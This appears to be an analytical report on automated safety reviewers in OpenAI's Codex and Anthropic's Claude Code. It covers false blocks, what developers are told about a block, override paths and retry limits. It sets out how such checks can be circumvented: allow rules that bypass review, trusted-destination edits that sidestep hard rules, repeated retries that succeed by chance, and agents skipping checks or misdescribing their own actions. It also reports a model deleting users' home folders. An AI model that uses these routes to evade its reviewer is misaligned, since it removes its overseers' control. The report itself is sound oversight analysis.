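OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program on 9 July 2026. An independent record of the release, Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), lists no change to Auto-review. But a reviewer's instructions can change without a prominent notice, and Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, attributes a new prompt for Auto-review to that version. (Guardian is another name for the reviewer.)

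OpenAI withdrew the change in version 0.144.2 on 13 July. According to the release notes that Vaughan quotes, that version restored the reviewer's earlier policy, request format and tool behaviour after OpenAI rolled back "a prompting regression" (a regression is a change that makes software worse).

Vaughan writes that the new prompt made the reviewer treat ordinary pushes to private repositories as data leaks, package releases as attacks on other people's software, and routine password changes as theft. These claims are poorly supported. For the pushes, Vaughan cites the release notes for 0.144.0, but OpenAI is unlikely to have listed faults there that emerged only after the release. The article gives no source for the other two effects and no count of false blocks.

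Vaughan also lists complaints from Codex's public issue tracker. Judging by their titles, they concern a separate filter that flags suspected hacking, and some date from before July, so they can't confirm what Auto-review did between 9 and 13 July.

The evidence for the rollback itself is stronger, but the quoted note doesn't explain what went wrong. A "prompting regression" could mean that more actions were wrongly blocked, that more were wrongly allowed, or that the reviewer couldn't process requests properly. OpenAI also restored the request format and tool behaviour, so it had probably changed more than the policy's wording.

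Vaughan is right that no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt will be better in every case, but OpenAI can still compare an old and a new prompt on recorded requests. It tested Auto-review in a similar way in the spring, using requests that its employees had approved. If the new prompt blocked ordinary pushes, testing it on a modest number of them should have revealed the problem. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it ran such a test before the release.

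The episode shows why trust in these reviewers is hard to calibrate. A developer may have learned over several months which actions Auto-review allows, and one update can make that knowledge wrong. By Lee and See's standard, the developer's trust should fall on 9 July and recover on 13 July, but few developers read release notes closely enough to adjust their trust this way.

Trust is especially unlikely to recover among developers who switched to Full Access during those four days. Auto-review no longer checks their agents' actions, so they won't see that it has improved, as developers who kept using it eventually will. They would need some other reason to try it again. A short period of false blocks could therefore keep developers from using auto-review for much longer, although nobody has reported how many Codex users changed modes in July.

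### What a false block costs

The harm from a false block depends largely on what the agent does next. When OpenAI's Auto-review refuses a request, the main agent receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the agent found an alternative after 4 of the 7 blocks. With only seven blocks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 18% to 90%. Trębacz and colleagues also report that, across OpenAI's internal use, the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials. They don't separate false blocks from correct ones, so the agent may recover less often after false ones.

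If the agent has another way to do the task, such as using a library already in the project instead of a package from an unfamiliar site, the developer loses a few seconds and may never hear about the block.

Even then, the alternative can be worse than the original plan. An agent that can't contact a test server might run only the tests that work offline and submit code with an undetected fault. The developer would see poor work and might blame the agent, although a false block was partly responsible. A vendor that counts every continued task as a recovery would miss this problem.

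A false block wastes more time when the agent has to stop and nobody is there. Zhou told Vorwerck about an agent he started at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If a false block had stopped it at 11 p.m., he would have lost six hours of its work and probably found out the next morning. The same block during the day might have delayed him by a minute.

In the snapshot, the agent stopped to ask the user after 3 of 720 reviewed actions, or one in 240, which gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. At that rate, a run with 240 reviewed actions would have a 63% chance of stopping at least once, if the stops were independent. Because there were only three stops, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 80 and one in 1,200. Some of the stops may have been correct, in which case the lost hours might have been worth it.

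Codex aborts the agent's current turn, its work on one request, after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI does this to make the agent less likely to game the reviewer. But a reviewer that keeps misjudging one legitimate step can end the whole run. For instance, an agent might try three reasonable ways to publish a package and have all three refused for the same mistaken reason.

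Longer unattended runs also make each stop more disruptive. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Developers therefore have good reason to leave the agent alone, and are less likely to be there when it stops. A reviewer can interrupt much less often than manual approval did and still cause long delays.

Before auto mode existed, Zhou had built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. In that design, a false alarm only delays the work until the person answers. But if the model refers one action in ten, a long run could produce hundreds of messages, and approval fatigue would return.

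### Customer reports and missing measurements

About 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, according to an internal analysis of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and works "without dragging on legitimate tasks". The figure can't support either claim, because Vorwerck doesn't report that anyone checked which blocks were right.

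The count also doesn't distinguish a session with one block from a session with twelve, and it leaves out dangerous actions that the reviewer allowed. Gusto could learn much more by having engineers judge a random sample of blocks, preferably engineers who hadn't worked in those sessions. The researchers who studied drug alerts judged overrides in a similar way.

Kunsman told Vorwerck that when auto mode stopped him, the block made sense because the agent was drifting from his request. He is well placed to judge what he asked for, but he described the stops as rare, and people may remember an impressive block better than a trivial one. His account suggests that some blocks at Gusto were correct, but it can't show what share of them were.

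Developers who dislike the reviewer's judgements can adjust its instructions instead of accepting those judgements or turning it off. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, teams working on core intellectual property changed how permissive the instructions were. This may keep developers from abandoning the reviewer, though making it more permissive could also cause it to miss more actions it should block. Vorwerck gives no error rates from before or after the changes.

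No published study appears to track developers' trust before and after false blocks by auto mode or Auto-review. Usage figures are a weak substitute. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (units of text that a model processes) used in Codex's desktop app at OpenAI, and that its share was growing. This suggests that false blocks weren't driving many employees away, although a minority of enthusiastic users could account for most of the total, because long unattended runs use far more tokens than short sessions.

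People may also turn a reviewer off for reasons unrelated to its errors. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user asked whether Auto-review could be disabled because it accounted for a surprisingly large share of their organisation's Codex activity, but didn't complain about false blocks. If a vendor treated every decision to disable the reviewer as a sign of distrust, it would also be counting users who were concerned about usage.

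On 16 July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on several reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The model had tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the folder by mistake. OpenAI found that this happened most often in Full Access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review. Sottiaux didn't say why those users had chosen that mode, so the deletions can't be attributed to earlier false blocks, even though the rollback had happened only three days before.

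OpenAI may already have the data to test the connection, since Trębacz and colleagues write that it monitors rejection rates, user overrides, added delay and frequently flagged commands. Because the July change lasted only four days, OpenAI could check whether people who installed the new version used overrides and switched to Full Access more often after 9 July, and whether they returned to Auto-review after 13 July. This would measure behaviour rather than trust, but it would show whether any brief rise in false blocks had a lasting effect.

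## What developers are told about a blocked action

A developer whose agent is stopped from deleting a branch needs to know what the reviewer blocked and why. Vendors can publish the rules before anyone runs an agent, which helps developers phrase their requests. They can give a reason when they block an action, which helps the developer deal with that command. They can also release overall figures afterwards, which help employers decide whether to use the reviewer.

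Anthropic publishes its rules in great detail but in most sessions gives no real reason for a block. According to Salerno and colleagues, Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approval and decisions by a model, with limited transparency and control.

### Rules published in advance

OpenAI publishes Auto-review's default policy in Codex's open-source repository. A company can replace the section that describes its own circumstances, and individual developers can set their own policy, though the company's takes precedence. The published policy is therefore not always the one that applies to a developer, who may have to ask their employer for the rest. The repository also keeps earlier versions, so a developer who notices new blocks after an update can check whether the wording has changed.

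The command `claude auto-mode defaults` prints Claude Code's rules in four lists: actions the reviewer must always block, actions it blocks unless the user has authorised them, exceptions, and a description of what it should trust. A developer can also look up one rule by its label. Looking up "Git Destructive" before asking an agent to clean up old branches, for example, would show that the request has to name both the operation and its target. This is much more useful than anything Claude Code displays after the block.

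A second command, `claude auto-mode config`, prints the rules in force once the developer's and the company's settings have been applied to the defaults. According to Anthropic, a custom list replaces the built-in one unless it includes a marker that stands for the defaults. A developer who adds a single rule about database migrations and forgets the marker loses the built-in blocks on force-pushes and production releases. The developer could see the loss in the printed list, but not in the new rule itself. A third command, `claude auto-mode critique`, has a model look for custom rules that are ambiguous or likely to cause false blocks. This could matter a good deal, because the models in Beno's study improved substantially when their rules came with examples.

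The printed rules don't fully determine what the reviewer will do, because it also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file and any restrictions the developer has stated in the conversation, neither of which is part of the four lists. The rules also change often. Anthropic's list of default blocks records seven batches of additions between versions 2.1.195 and 2.1.261, so a developer who read it in the summer would soon have been out of date.

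### What reaches the agent and what reaches the person

When Auto-review denies a request, Codex returns the reviewer's written rationale to the main agent, along with an instruction not to work around the denial. The developer can open a list of up to ten recent denials in a conversation, and Codex displays a warning if it aborts the turn after repeated denials. But if the agent stops to ask for help, the developer may first learn the reason from the agent's account. An agent trying to finish its task might describe a serious objection as a technicality. Codex keeps transcripts of the reviewer's sessions on the developer's machine, so the developer can check the agent's account against them.

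Since version 2.1.208, most Claude Code sessions have given the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" as the reason for a block, because the reviewer only scores severity. The text doesn't identify which rule applied or which permission was missing. Some sessions use a reviewing model that writes a short explanation, but Anthropic selects the model and the developer can't change it.

The agent receives the same few words, but it also has the exact command it proposed. The developer may have to search for it, because Claude Code reports the block in several places and some of them omit the command.

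| Where the block appears | What the developer sees | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice near the input box | The tool and the reason | The command or web address |
| List of recent denials | For shell commands, a description that the agent wrote | The command itself |
| The call in the conversation | The command and the reason | Part or all of the command, until the developer expands a shortened entry |

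The second row is the most troubling. Anthropic keeps the agent's prose away from the reviewer so that the agent can't argue for its own action, but a developer who opens the list of denials to check the reviewer's decision reads a description written by that same agent. The agent might write "Remove stale branches" for a command that names three branches belonging to a colleague. It could do so without intending to deceive, since it may sincerely believe that the branches are stale.

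Many developers already distrust agents' descriptions of their own actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents expressed doubt about the actions agents claimed to be taking, and 67.0% said they check reasoning traces or logs to review an agent's work. One interviewee had approved an action and then seen the agent do something different from what they expected.

Companies that add their own checks to Claude Code also have to choose who sees the reason for a decision. They can write a hook, a script that runs before each action and can allow it, deny it or ask the developer. Claude Code sends the hook's reason to the developer if the hook asks, but to the agent if it denies the action. If a company's denial reads "request access from the platform team", the developer finds out only if the agent passes the message on.

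### Blocks without a verdict

Claude Code sometimes blocks an action that the reviewing model never evaluated. The model may be overloaded, the conversation may be too long for it, or its answer may be unreadable. A separate safety check can also reject the request to the model, presumably because the material under review itself looks dangerous. Blocking is the cautious response in each case, because an attacker could otherwise get an action through by making the review fail.

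Anthropic's *错误参考*, the Chinese edition of its error reference, lists separate messages for these failures. One reads "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". Another reports that the model is temporarily unavailable and, since version 2.1.229, can add a cause such as a timeout or a lost connection. The text beneath the blocked call therefore lets a developer tell whether the action was evaluated and rejected or could not be evaluated.

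A developer who relies on notifications may miss some failures. If a safety check refuses the reviewer's request, or the reviewer's answer is unreadable, Claude Code denies the action without notifying the developer or adding the denial to the list of recent denials. In an unattended run, the agent then carries on with its other work, so the developer might come back to a task that looks finished but is missing a step.

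Failures and judgements need different remedies. After a timeout, the developer should wait and try again. If they mistake it for a judgement, they might add an unnecessary allow rule that stays in force for months. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe.

Anthropic has made some of its messages more specific since September 2026, when its documentation still gave "Blocked by classifier" as the usual reason for a block. By late October, its error reference included one message for when the server-side reviewer returned no verdict and another for when the server had returned no verdict for ten responses in a row.

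By November, Anthropic had also documented a denial for when a company's hook rewrites an action after the server has reviewed it. In some sessions, the agent then reads that "a hook changed this call's input after auto mode reviewed it". The agent can propose the rewritten action for the server to review. If it repeats that version exactly, Claude Code ignores any further rewriting by the hook, so the action that runs is the one the server reviewed. These additions cover failures and rewritten actions but don't explain an ordinary block.

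### Figures published afterwards

A developer who sees only "Blocked by classifier" has little besides overall error rates to help decide how much weight to give the block. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, Anthropic's error rates from March 2026 imply that about one block in six is correct, though this can't settle whether a particular block was right.

A single average can also hide large differences between rules, as it did between kinds of drug alert. Figures for each rule would help developers far more, but a vendor can compile them only if it knows which rule led to each block. That may be harder to know when the reviewer returns only a severity score.

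Figures from flagged sessions, such as those in Anthropic's comparison with manual approval, can show the harm that got through but little of the legitimate work that auto mode stopped. Vendors could also report failed reviews separately, because an employer may accept a strict reviewer more readily than an unreliable one.

### How much of a reason to give

The best argument for fuller reasons is that they let someone fix the problem. For example, auto mode blocks the deletion of a folder whose path appears only as a variable, and the agent can clear the block by writing out the path. An agent told only "Blocked by classifier" may try a different deletion command with the same variable, which fails for the same reason. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, so an unattended agent could stall over something it could have corrected in one step. Its guesses would also look much like attempts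 to get around the reviewer.

Developers also have to guess how to respond to a false block, because the fixed text doesn't indicate which of Anthropic's recommended remedies applies. If the agent needs a destination throughout the task, Anthropic recommends that the developer list it as trusted. If the developer wants a command to run without review from now on, they should add an allow rule. If they intended only a single action, they should say so in their next message. A wrong guess can be risky, because an allow rule written for one unusual command also covers later uses of it. When a written explanation does appear, Anthropic advises treating it as a hint about what information the reviewer lacked.

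A useful reason can be short. When Anthropic described auto mode in March, it explained several blocks in one sentence each. Auto mode blocked one attempt to share material because the user might consider it confidential. In another case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with a flag that skipped the check. Auto mode blocked the second attempt because it could affect shared infrastructure. A developer can dispute either reason by supplying a fact, for example that the material is already public, but a message like "Blocked by classifier" doesn't include a reason they could dispute.

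Explaining why an action was blocked might also teach developers what the reviewer will accept, though the evidence is indirect. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt showed the consequence. But they were making the decisions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how developers respond when a reviewer explains a decision already made.

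A fluent explanation might persuade a developer to accept a false block. Similarly, students in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiment relied too much on an aid once they knew why it might err. Developers may also stop reading explanations they see often, as they do with approval prompts.

Speed and cost are weak arguments for keeping reasons brief if the reviewer writes a reason only after it blocks an action. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review denied 7 of 10,000 actions. If each explanation took ten seconds to write, that would add 70 seconds in total. Explaining every approval as well would take much more time and money and help developers much less.

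The risk of helping an attacker is more serious. If a malicious web page has taken control of the agent, a precise reason for each block would show the agent what to change in its next attempt. Attackers can already get much of this information from the published rules, but a reason also reveals how the reviewer interpreted a particular action. This risk supports limiting the agent's attempts, as both vendors do, and controlling what the agent receives. It is a poor argument for withholding the reason from the developer, who can already read the rules and is the person entitled to grant permission.

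A model's explanation for blocking an action may not reflect what caused its decision. If a reviewer produces only a severity score and a model writes the explanation afterwards, that explanation is a plausible reconstruction. If the reviewer writes its reasoning before it decides, that reasoning is more likely to have influenced the decision, though it may not have.

Vendors can test the reason given for a block by changing the fact it cites. For example, if the reason given for blocking an upload is that the reviewer didn't recognise the destination, adding that destination to the trusted list should clear the block. If the block persists, the reason was wrong or incomplete. Sharma and colleagues found that some of auto mode's decisions change between identical runs, so vendors need to repeat the test several times. A vendor could run it on a sample of blocks and publish how often the reasons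 pass the test.

On balance, the developer should get a short explanation that names the rule and the missing fact. The agent should get enough of that explanation to find a safer approach. This would take little effort, and an explanation tied to specific facts is easier to check than a general one.

### A worked notice for a blocked upload

Suppose a program crashes while reading a spreadsheet file, and the developer tells the agent to "send the library's maintainers something that reproduces the crash". The agent prepares to upload a file called "customer-export.csv" as a public gist, a GitHub page for sharing snippets of text. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from uploading to a gist any content from a file whose name marks it as sensitive, unless the user has named both the file and the destination.

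Claude Code's short notice would report that auto mode denied a shell command, with the reason "Blocked by classifier". A fuller notice could read like this:

| Part of the notice | Text for the developer |
|---|---|
| Status | The reviewer judged this action and blocked it. The upload did not run. |
| Exact action | `gh gist create --public customer-export.csv` would publish this file for anyone to read. |
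| Rule | A file whose name suggests user data may not enter a gist unless you have named the file and the destination. |
| Missing authorisation | You asked for something that reproduces the crash. You did not name this file or a public gist. |
| Evidence | The reviewer had the file's name but not its contents. |
| Safer alternative | The agent can create a file of invented rows that causes the same crash and save it in the project folder for you to check. |
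| Override | To publish this file anyway, name the file and the destination in your next message, or mark the action for retry in the list of recent denials. |

The program can fill in the status and the command without a model, so the agent can't paraphrase them. The reviewer has to supply the rule and the missing authorisation, so a severity score alone isn't enough. The developer needs the evidence row because the file's name may have misled the reviewer. If the file contains only invented customers, the developer can see the reviewer's mistake at once, and if the customers are real, the developer has reason to welcome the block.

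The override row has to match the rule that blocked the action. Some of auto mode's rules apply whatever the user says. For those rules, the notice should state that the developer can't authorise the action, so that they don't waste time rephrasing the request. The agent's copy can omit this row and include an instruction not to publish the file by another route.

If the reviewer had timed out, the status would instead read: "The reviewer did not judge this action because its request timed out. Wait a moment and try again. You do not need to change any rules." The rows for the rule and the missing authorisation should then stay empty, because the reviewer made no judgement to report in them.

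## How a blocked action can be overridden

A developer may decide that a blocked action should run anyway. Any override involves four choices: who may grant it, which actions it covers, how long it lasts, and whether anything checks the action again before it runs. Approving the deletion of one named branch, once, gives up very little protection, whereas a rule that exempts every Git push from review gives up a lot and stays in force even if the developer forgets about it.

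In both Codex and Claude Code, the person working with the agent can grant most overrides alone, so the software has to reliably recognise which messages come from that person. Claude Code used to treat messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic notifications from other services) as if someone had typed them. Anthropic has since fixed this, so these messages can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode.

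### One exact action, reviewed again

Suppose Codex's Auto-review has refused to let the agent delete a branch called "old-login" from the server, and the developer does want it gone. As OpenAI described the process in May 2026, it has five steps:

1. The developer runs the command `/approve`, which opens a list of up to ten recent denials from the conversation.
2. They select the deletion. Codex records an approval for that exact action, valid for one retry in the same context.
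3. Codex adds a marker to the conversation showing that the developer has approved this action.
4. The agent tries again, and the request goes back to Auto-review, which now has the approval as evidence.
5. Auto-review applies its policy. It can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, so deleting "old-search" afterwards would need another one.

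The second review is useful because a refusal can have different causes. If Auto-review refused because "clean up old branches" was too vague, the approval supplies what was missing. If company policy forbids agents to delete shared branches regardless of what the user wants, the approval changes nothing. But Auto-review may also have misjudged the risk the first time and may do so again, leaving the developer still blocked after using the narrowest override available.

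### Claude Code's list of recent blocks

Claude Code has a similar list, but Anthropic has described it in two ways. In September 2026, Anthropic's page on permission modes described a retry "with a manual approval", which seems to mean that the developer's decision replaces the reviewer's. In the same week, its page on configuring auto mode described a weaker override, in which the developer marks the action for retry and closes the menu, and Claude Code then sends the agent a message that it may try the call again.

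By late November, the page on permission modes had moved closer to the second description. Anthropic now writes that the developer can approve the action "so Claude may retry". Approval therefore lets the agent try again but doesn't itself run the command. Neither page makes clear whether the reviewer evaluates the second attempt like any other.

Two changes in October made the list safer to use. Anthropic notes that a developer can now highlight a blocked shell command to read the command itself, not just the agent's description of it. Since 30 October, according to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code has also refused approval for any call the developer can't read in full, even if the terminal window is simply too short. Most sessions now also name the rule behind a block, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of showing the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", so the developer can look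 up what would clear the block.

The developer can also approve the action in an ordinary message that names both the action and its target. Anthropic adds that this covers one action unless the developer says it is a standing approval.

The main ways to get a blocked action through differ on all but the first of the four choices:

| Override | What it covers | How long it lasts | Does a reviewer check the action again? |
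|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: `/approve` | The exact action | One retry | Yes, and it can refuse |
| Claude Code: list of recent blocks | The blocked call | A retry | Not clear from the documentation |
| Claude Code: approval in a message | The action and target named | One action, unless granted as standing | Yes |
| Claude Code: exception in the reviewer's rules | Whatever fits a description in prose | Until someone removes it | Yes |
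| Either product: fixed allow rule | Whatever command fits a pattern | Until someone removes it | Usually not |

In Claude Code, the two permanent entries are easy to confuse because both are called "allow". An exception in the reviewer's rules is an instruction the reviewer takes into account, while a fixed allow rule normally keeps the action from reaching the reviewer.

### Which rule wins in auto mode

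Whether an approval works depends on the kind of rule that blocked the action. Among Claude Code's fixed rules, deny rules come first, and Anthropic notes that even a more specific allow rule does not override them. If a company denies every command beginning with `aws`, the tool that controls Amazon's cloud, a rule allowing the harmless listing command `aws s3 ls` has no effect. Only someone who can edit the deny rule can make an exception to it.

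An action that no fixed rule settles, and that isn't exempt from review, goes to the reviewer, which applies four tiers as Anthropic describes them:

- Hard rules (`hard_deny`) block unconditionally. Neither an exception nor the developer's approval can clear them.
- Soft rules (`soft_deny`) block an action unless something in the next two tiers clears it.
- Exceptions (`allow`) clear actions that a soft rule would otherwise block.
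- Explicit intent clears the remaining soft blocks, if the developer's message is specific enough.

Companies and developers can both add to these lists. A developer can't delete the company's entries, but can override some of them by adding exceptions. Suppose a company adds a soft rule forbidding agents to run database migrations (changes to a database's structure) outside its approved tool, and a developer adds a personal exception for migrations on the test database. The reviewer combines the lists, finds that both the rule and the exception match, and allows the migration. Anthropic acknowledges this and warns that the combined rules are not "a hard policy boundary".

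### A force-push and an upload

No fixed rule covers either of two example actions. In the first, the agent has tidied a pull request and is about to force-push the branch "tidy-login". In the second, the developer has asked the agent to send part of the company's source code to an outside support firm that the company hasn't listed as trusted.

| Tier | Force-push | Upload of source code |
|---|---|---|
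| Hard rules | No default rule applies | The built-in data exfiltration rule applies, and the reviewer blocks the upload |
| Soft rules | The rule on destructive Git commands applies | Not reached |
| Exceptions | The default exception covers ordinary pushes, not force-pushes | Not reached |
| Explicit intent | "Clean up the PR" leaves the block in place; "force-push tidy-login" clears it | Not reached |

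Once the developer writes "force-push tidy-login", the push can run. If the agent tidies the branch again an hour later, it needs a new approval to push, which is sensible because a colleague may have added work in the meantime.

The developer can't clear the upload by rephrasing the request, even if they name the exact files and the firm. A specific request can clear some other uploads, and would have cleared the customer file that auto mode blocked from being uploaded to a public gist.

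Even under the hard rule, the developer has several options. Anthropic suggests leaving auto mode and answering the ordinary permission prompt when the reviewer blocks a step. The developer could also write a fixed allow rule for the upload command, which would take effect before the reviewer applied any hard rule. The company can prevent this by sending every shell command to the reviewer regardless of allow rules. Or the developer could add the support firm to their own list of trusted destinations. The reviewer uses that list to decide what counts as external, so the hard rule would presumably no longer apply to the upload.

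A hard rule therefore stops an agent, an attacker who controls the agent, and a developer who grants permission without much thought, but not a developer who is willing to change settings. To bind developers as well, an employer needs a fixed deny rule in its centrally managed settings, which developers can't override.

Fixed deny rules have the opposite weakness, because they match the text of a command and not its effect. Anthropic's example is a rule against commands beginning with `git push`, which doesn't match `git -C . push`, although both push. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form the agent usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program. A reviewer may recognise that the second form is also a push, so a company has reason to use both kinds of rule. For force-pushes, the Git server offers better protection than either, since it can stop anyone from overwriting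 a protected branch however they write the command.

### Limits on repeated attempts

An agent that keeps proposing blocked actions may have been blocked by mistake, or it may be trying to get around a correct block. Both products limit how long this can continue.

Claude Code pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, while the total runs for the whole session and resets only after it triggers a pause. Users can't change either limit. Codex's limits are three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews, both counted within one turn. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials.

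These limits can stop the same agent at different points. Suppose an agent repeatedly has two actions blocked and then one allowed, so it never has three blocks in a row. Codex would stop it at the 14th reviewed action and Claude Code at the 29th. If only every sixth action is blocked, the agent would reach Claude Code's limit at the 120th reviewed action but would never reach Codex's, because any fifty consecutive reviewed actions include at most nine blocks.

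A running total of blocks catches an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions at a slow rate, but it also penalises long sessions. At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only legitimate work would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions. Codex's moving window wouldn't be affected, because it fills only when the denial rate reaches about one in five.

When Claude Code reaches a limit, it goes back to asking the developer for approval, and auto mode resumes if the developer approves the action. If the developer refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working. The comment can make clear whether the developer objects to the specific command or to the whole step. Anthropic notes that a refusal without a comment stops the turn.

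Under this arrangement, an agent that keeps trying after being blocked can trigger a request for human approval, and people often approve. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. A developer who knows that the reviewer has just blocked three actions has more reason to be careful than those testers had, but nobody has measured whether developers are more careful. Codex aborts the turn instead of asking, which guards against careless approval but is more disruptive if the blocks were mistaken.

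After a block, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Anthropic for a time gave Claude a similar instruction, that a denial covers the outcome and not just the exact command, but withdrew it on 7 October without giving a reason in its release notes. Such a broad instruction should reduce attempts to get round correct blocks, but after a mistaken block it may also discourage the agent from trying an acceptable alternative.

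### When nobody is there to approve

Developers often run agents with no one watching, for instance as a nightly job that updates a project's libraries. Claude Code then has nobody to ask when it reaches a limit. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ends the process in this case. According to Anthropic's documentation from September and November, however, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude Code keeps working. This later description is presumably the current one.

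The change helps when the reviewer blocks an action by mistake. If it wrongly refuses three attempts to publish a package, the agent can still finish the tests and documentation, so the developer loses only the publishing step instead of a night's work.

But Anthropic had described the limit as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. An unattended run no longer has that backstop, and repeated attempts can succeed by chance. Sharma and colleagues found that 4% to 5% of auto mode's decisions changed between identical runs. Suppose the reviewer blocks a dangerous action 95% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 14% after three attempts and 64% after twenty. The true figures should be lower, because a reviewer that blocks an action once will probably block it again.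 But an agent with unlimited attempts still has better odds than one that must stop after three.

Developers can decide in advance what should happen when they are away. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode runs only actions that need no approval or already have it, and denies any that would cause a prompt. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting that denies such actions in ordinary terminal sessions too, so that the agent doesn't wait for an answer. In Codex, a developer can turn off approval requests. OpenAI points out that Auto-review then has nothing to review, so an agent that needs to leave the sandbox can't request approval.

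A vendor can also ask the developer for approval wherever they are. In October, Anthropic added a private card to its Slack version of Claude, with buttons to allow an action once or deny it. Other people in the thread see only that Claude is waiting. The card covers actions in connected services, not shell commands. The same approach would suit a coding agent that gets blocked after working hours, but only if such messages are rare.

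### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals restrict who can read a patient's record, but a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for an administrator to grant access. Many record systems therefore have an emergency override, often called "breaking the glass". The clinician gives a reason and gets access at once, and the hospital can review the override afterwards. This relies on clinicians knowing they may have to justify what they did.

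An emergency override works less well when its use becomes routine. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Many of the reasons staff recorded were ready-made or uninformative, and the log was too large to check for misuse.

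Overrides in Codex and Claude Code are as immediate as those in hospitals, but neither vendor describes asking the developer for a reason. A reason box would be easy to add, but judging by the hospital logs, developers who had to use it every day would soon fill it with entries like "needed for work".

Review after the fact also can't undo the harm some actions cause. A hospital can discipline a doctor who opens a record without good cause, but it can't restore the patient's privacy. Similarly, if a developer overrides a block and the agent deletes the only copy of a database, a review the next morning can't recover it. Emergency access makes more sense for a reversible action that can't wait, such as returning a broken website to its previous version at 3 a.m. For an irreversible action, a short delay while a second person checks it usually does less harm than the mistake would.

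Røstad and Edsberg also found that the informative reasons indicated where ordinary access rules needed to change so that staff wouldn't need an exception. Repeated overrides of an agent's reviewer could serve the same purpose. If ten developers a week approve uploads to the same internal server, the company should list that server as trusted.

### Single-use approvals and permanent exceptions

If overrides are too easy, the rule may no longer protect anything. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, and at Anthropic's March error rates about 83 of those would be blocked. Anthropic's testers approved 85% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. If developers considered every block and approved dangerous actions at the same rate, they would override about 71 of the 83 correct blocks, and only about 12 dangerous actions would stay blocked.

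That estimate is pessimistic. The agent gets past many blocks without the developer's help, so developers never consider them, and opening a list to reverse a refusal takes more thought than clicking "yes" on a prompt. Neither vendor has published how often users override a block or what share of those overrides were mistakes.

Developers who can't override a false block may switch the reviewer off, since many already bypass permission checks to avoid prompts. But it is simpler for them to open another terminal and run the command themselves, because the safety layer restricts only the agent. For a single branch deletion, this takes a few seconds and leaves the reviewer on. It doesn't help when the agent needs to repeat the blocked command dozens of times, or when nobody is there to run it.

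When choosing between a single-use approval and a permanent exception, how often a step is blocked seems a better guide than how annoying the block is. A single-use approval suits a step that rarely comes up, because the developer can consider the actual command and the permission expires after one use. If the reviewer blocks the same harmless step every hour, single-use approvals bring back approval fatigue, and a permanent exception is safer if it is narrow.

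An exception that looks narrow can still allow destructive commands. When a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the resulting rule applies to all future sessions in that repository. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that allows any command beginning with `devbox run`, which starts other programs inside a prepared environment. That rule also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. Anthropic advises allowing one specific inner command instead, such as the one that runs the tests.

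Claude Code limits some of this damage. It offers to save a rule only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, and approvals for file changes expire at the end of the session. No allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical location, such as the user's home folder.

OpenAI recommends handling frequent requests by changing what the sandbox allows, for example by giving the agent write access to one extra folder, "instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever". This is good advice for routine work, because the sandbox still limits what the agent can reach and the reviewer has fewer requests to judge. It doesn't suit force-pushes or production databases, where permanent access would expose what the developer most wants to protect. Approving each of those actions separately is worth the interruption.

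## Appeals against blocks on a model or an account

Developers can override many of an automated reviewer's blocks because the reviewer mainly protects them and their employers from the agent. Vendors also run safeguards that protect other people from the user. If users could override these safeguards, they would not stop an attacker, who would approve the attack.

Suppose a developer fixes a flaw in their company's login page, then asks the agent to test the fix by writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and running it against a test server. A criminal trying to break in could send almost the same request. Whether the request is legitimate depends on who is asking and who owns the server, and the vendor can't learn either from the wording alone.

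Other companies' tools can't lift these blocks either. Cursor, a code editor that offers several vendors' models, told a user in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* that the block came from Anthropic and Cursor couldn't influence the decision. It suggested switching to another model or applying to Anthropic's verification programme.

### How a request ends up with a weaker model

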